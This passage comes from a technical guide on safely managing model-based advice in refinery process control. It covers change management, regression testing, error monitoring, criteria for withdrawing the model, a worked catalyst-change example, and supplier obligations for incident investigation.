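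| Alarm limits | Operators have less time to act than the screen shows | Recalculate deadlines and repeat the operator drills |

The last four are changes to the plant, which a site should already review. Its change form also needs to cover whether any model takes input from the item being changed or was trained on data from it. A refinery that changes crude every week can't hold a full review each time, but it can approve a range of feeds in advance and check that each delivery falls within it.

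The US Department of Energy handbook *Management of Change* (2004) quotes the rule's further requirement to consider how long a change will last. A two-week trial of a new prompt should end automatically, with the old prompt restored. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change*, requires sites to update operating procedures that a change affects. A language model that reads those procedures needs the updated versions the same day.

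Markussen and colleagues list continuous learning as one remedy for declining model accuracy. But a model that retrains itself on live data never has a tested version. DNV warns that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. This may be true of a continuously learning model, but a frozen version changes only when someone replaces it. The site can collect data continuously and release a new version a few times a year.

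### When a correction for one unit harms another

Suppose a simple shared model uses one number for the effect of cooling water temperature on the pressure in two columns. The true effect is 0.02 bar per °C in the debutaniser and 0.04 bar per °C in a column at the alkylation unit. With equal amounts of data from both, training that minimises squared error gives 0.03. When the water is 10 °C warmer than usual, the model's pressure forecast is 0.10 bar too high for the debutaniser and 0.10 bar too low for the other column.

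The debutaniser's operators complain about false warnings, so the supplier adds data from that column until there is three times as much as from the other. The number becomes (3 × 0.02 + 0.04)/4, or 0.025. The debutaniser's error halves to 0.05 bar, but the other column's forecast is now 0.15 bar too low. The average size of the two errors is still 0.10 bar, even though the change has reduced the false warnings at the debutaniser and increased the hazard at the other column.

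A real network has many more numbers and might keep the two columns apart, but only testing can show whether it does. Five regression tests, repeated on every new version, would help:

- forecasts for each unit in each regime, with a separate pass limit for each
- the old and new versions' advice on the same inputs, with an engineer reviewing every large difference
- valves whose effects engineers already know
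- cases that link units, such as advice to cut reboiler heat when the gas compressor is full
- every past incident and hazardous recommendation at the site

The first test would reveal the error in the example. The second might reveal problems in conditions for which nobody wrote a test.

Markussen and colleagues point out that regression testing is harder when software, such as a language model, can give different answers to the same input. If a new version gives hazardous advice in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Removing the randomness for the test would make the results repeatable, but some of the answers that operators could receive would go untested.

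### Monitoring each unit in each regime

| Measure | How to count it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Forecast minus result, keeping the sign | A bad sensor, a changed process or a faulty version |
| Missed events | Upsets without a warning in time to act | The model doesn't cover a new kind of fault |
| Refused advice | Refusals that engineers later judge right or wrong | Worse advice, or a change in how operators treat it |
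| Constraint approaches | Hours near each limit, such as the vent valve more than 80% open | The advice is using up safety margin |
| Demands on the safety system | Trips and relief valve openings, with any advice followed beforehand | A serious problem, though usually too rare to show a trend |

Engineers should keep these figures separately for every unit and regime.

A forecast can look wrong because the operator followed good advice. If the model forecasts a peak of 11.0 bar and the operator then cuts the heat, a peak of 10.7 bar doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was mistaken. The software should store a forecast for each choice on the screen and score only the one that matches what the operator did.

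Controllers can also hide errors. The pressure forecast can stay accurate while the vent valve opens further and the column runs out of capacity, so the site should monitor the forecast of the valve's opening too.

CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, which detects unusual values in a series of results. Suppose errors in the valve forecast have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A common rule is to flag an average error that exceeds three standard errors. For the last 57 errors, this limit is 3 × 5/√57, or about 2 points, if the errors are independent. Four-hour forecasts that don't overlap give six errors a day, so 57 errors take nine and a half days to collect. A lasting bias of 2 points would have an even chance of being flagged by then. Faster faults need alarms and limits that don't depend on this calculation.

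Engineers should also reopen the assurance case after a flag. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls this pattern "continuous recertification", in which monitoring triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation. Here, the engineers would reopen claim 2.

### Sensor, process or model

A rise in prediction error has three likely causes, which need different repairs. Four checks help to separate them.

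| Check | Drifting sensor | Changed process | Degraded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reading with a separate instrument | They disagree | They agree | They agree |
| Run stored data from the approval tests through the live model | Same answers as before | Same answers as before | Different or worse answers |
| Run the last approved version on today's data | Also wrong | Also wrong | More accurate |
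| Measure the effect of a small, approved change | Normal on a separate instrument | Different from before | Normal |

A frozen model doesn't degrade with use, so "degraded" here means that a software fault, a bad update or an unannounced change in a supplier's cloud has altered its answers. Markussen and colleagues use "model deterioration" more broadly, to include a process that has moved away from the training data. The narrower meaning is more useful for repairs, because restoring an old version fixes only this kind of degradation. Two causes can occur together, so engineers should finish all the checks even if the first finds a fault.

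### Withdrawing the model

Before live use, when nobody is under pressure to keep production going, the site should agree on what will make it withdraw the affected advice. Reasonable triggers include:

- a trip or relief valve acts after operators followed the advice
- the model gives hazardous advice that no safeguard blocked
- a monitored error crosses its limit in any unit and regime
- the live version, prompt or sensor mapping differs from the approved one
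- the supplier reports a fault that could affect the advice

Any shift operator should be able to withdraw the model immediately without asking permission. The control system should withdraw it automatically if data stops arriving or the version is wrong. Only the operations manager who accepted the risk should be able to restore the model's advice. A withdrawal can cover one output or the whole model, but until engineers know the cause of the problem, it should cover every output that uses the suspect data.

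When a model is withdrawn in advisory mode, operators return to their written procedures and the existing controls. In closed-loop mode, the control system also has to restore any setpoints the model moved, in the order the site prepared for disconnection. Engineers can restore the last approved version if an update caused the problem, but this won't help if the plant has changed.

Before anyone restarts or updates the server, engineers should save the model's exact version, prompts and settings, and the documents it used. They should also save the inputs as the model received them, because the historian's copy may differ. The record should include what appeared on the screen, what the operator did, the result of every check, and any difference between the systems' clocks.

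Before restarting a withdrawn model, the site should require a confirmed cause, a correction, a full set of regression tests, a new period of shadow operation and a new signature. If nobody can find the cause, the operations manager should approve only a narrower use in which the same failure couldn't cause harm.

### A new catalyst in the cracker

Suppose the site switches its cracker to a catalyst that makes more butane and lighter gas from the same oil. It replaces 2% of the catalyst each day, so the new catalyst's share after t days is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. The site reviews the change, but the review form has no question about the model.

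The debutaniser's vent valve used to be 40% open at a feed of 92 tonnes an hour, and the model still forecasts 40%. If the new catalyst were the only change, the valve would be 80% open.

| Day | Share of new catalyst | Vent valve opening | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13% | 45% | The average of the last 57 errors reaches the 2-point limit |
| 15 | 26% | Just over 50% | The rule outside the model starts blocking advice to raise the feed |
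| 60 | 70% | 68% | A hot afternoon could open the valve fully |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | The process is nearly stable again |

The pressure stays at its setpoint throughout, so an operator watching only the pressure would notice nothing.

When the flag appears on day 7, the shift operator withdraws the feed advice. A field operator confirms the valve's position, the stored tests give the same answers as before, and the previous version of the model is also wrong. Laboratory results show more butane in the feed. The process has changed, so the engineers also withdraw the advice on the cracker's temperature and the forecasts for the gas compressor and the alkylation unit, which use the same estimate of gas production. Before returning to the column's predictive controller, they also check its model, because they fitted it to data from the old catalyst.

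Restoring an earlier version wouldn't help, since every version was trained on data from the old catalyst. Adding a correction to the forecast could be dangerous, even though it looks easier. Suppose each extra tonne an hour of feed opened the valve by 2 percentage points with the old catalyst and opens it by 3 with the new one. Once only the new catalyst is in use, a 40-point correction gives the correct forecast of 80% at the current feed of 92 tonnes an hour. But the model still uses the old rate of 2 points per tonne, so it forecasts 92% for a feed of 98 tonnes an hour. The valve would actually open to 98%, leaving almost no room to respond to a disturbance.

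Retraining on day 30 would also be too early, because the data would only cover mixtures with up to 45% new catalyst. The site can keep the model in shadow operation until about day 150, or add the new catalyst's share as an input and test the model on mixtures left out of training. In either case, engineers should confirm the effect of small feed changes before the operations manager restores the model's advice. Five months without the advice could be expensive, so it makes sense to plan the model's update before ordering a new catalyst.

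### Who is responsible for what

| Party | Before live use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Sets the scope, owns the hazard review and assurance case, and accepts the risk | Monitors the model, reviews changes and withdraws it when necessary |
| Model supplier | Provides test results, known limits and a list of component models | Reports faults, announces changes in advance and keeps old versions |
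| Integrator | Connects the systems, maps the sensors and tests the limits | Repeats those tests when connections or instruments change |
| Independent assessor | Challenges the case and repeats a sample of the tests | Reviews major changes and serious incidents |

The assessor shouldn't have built or sold the model, and their fee shouldn't depend on approval. The assessor gives an opinion, but the operations manager decides whether to accept the risk.

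Each party can write its own part of the assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases in which a supplier makes claims about the safety of its component, and the case for the larger system uses those claims. Hafver describes "assurance contracts" that keep such modules consistent. The supplier might claim that its forecast of the valve's opening is accurate for the catalysts in the training data. If the site's case relied on that forecast for all catalysts, comparing the two modules would reveal the mismatch before the new catalyst arrived.

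### Investigating a proprietary model

After an accident, investigators need to know what inputs the model received, what it advised and whether changing one input would have changed that advice. They can find out much of this without seeing the model's source code or learned parameters if they can run the same version again.

The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep every version used at the site in working order for a fixed period, such as ten years. An independent assessor should be able to run each version in a secure setting, with the original inputs and with altered ones. If the product depends on another company's language model, the supplier needs the right to keep a copy in case that company retires it. If the supplier can't get that right, the site should know before it signs that a full replay may become impossible. Saved prompts and answers would still record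 the model's output, but the assessor couldn't use them to test how it would have responded under other conditions.

The contract also has to give investigators the version history, the dates and sources of the training data, the known faults and the results of earlier tests. It should require the supplier to preserve its logs by a deadline, perhaps 24 hours after the site asks, and to have its engineers answer questions. Suppliers have good reason to protect their designs and other customers' data, and a confidentiality agreement can do that, but it must let the site share its findings with regulators, its own workers and other sites that use the model. US process safety rules already require employers to give their incident investigators the information they need, even if it is a trade secret, but a site can't do this if its supplier withholds the information.
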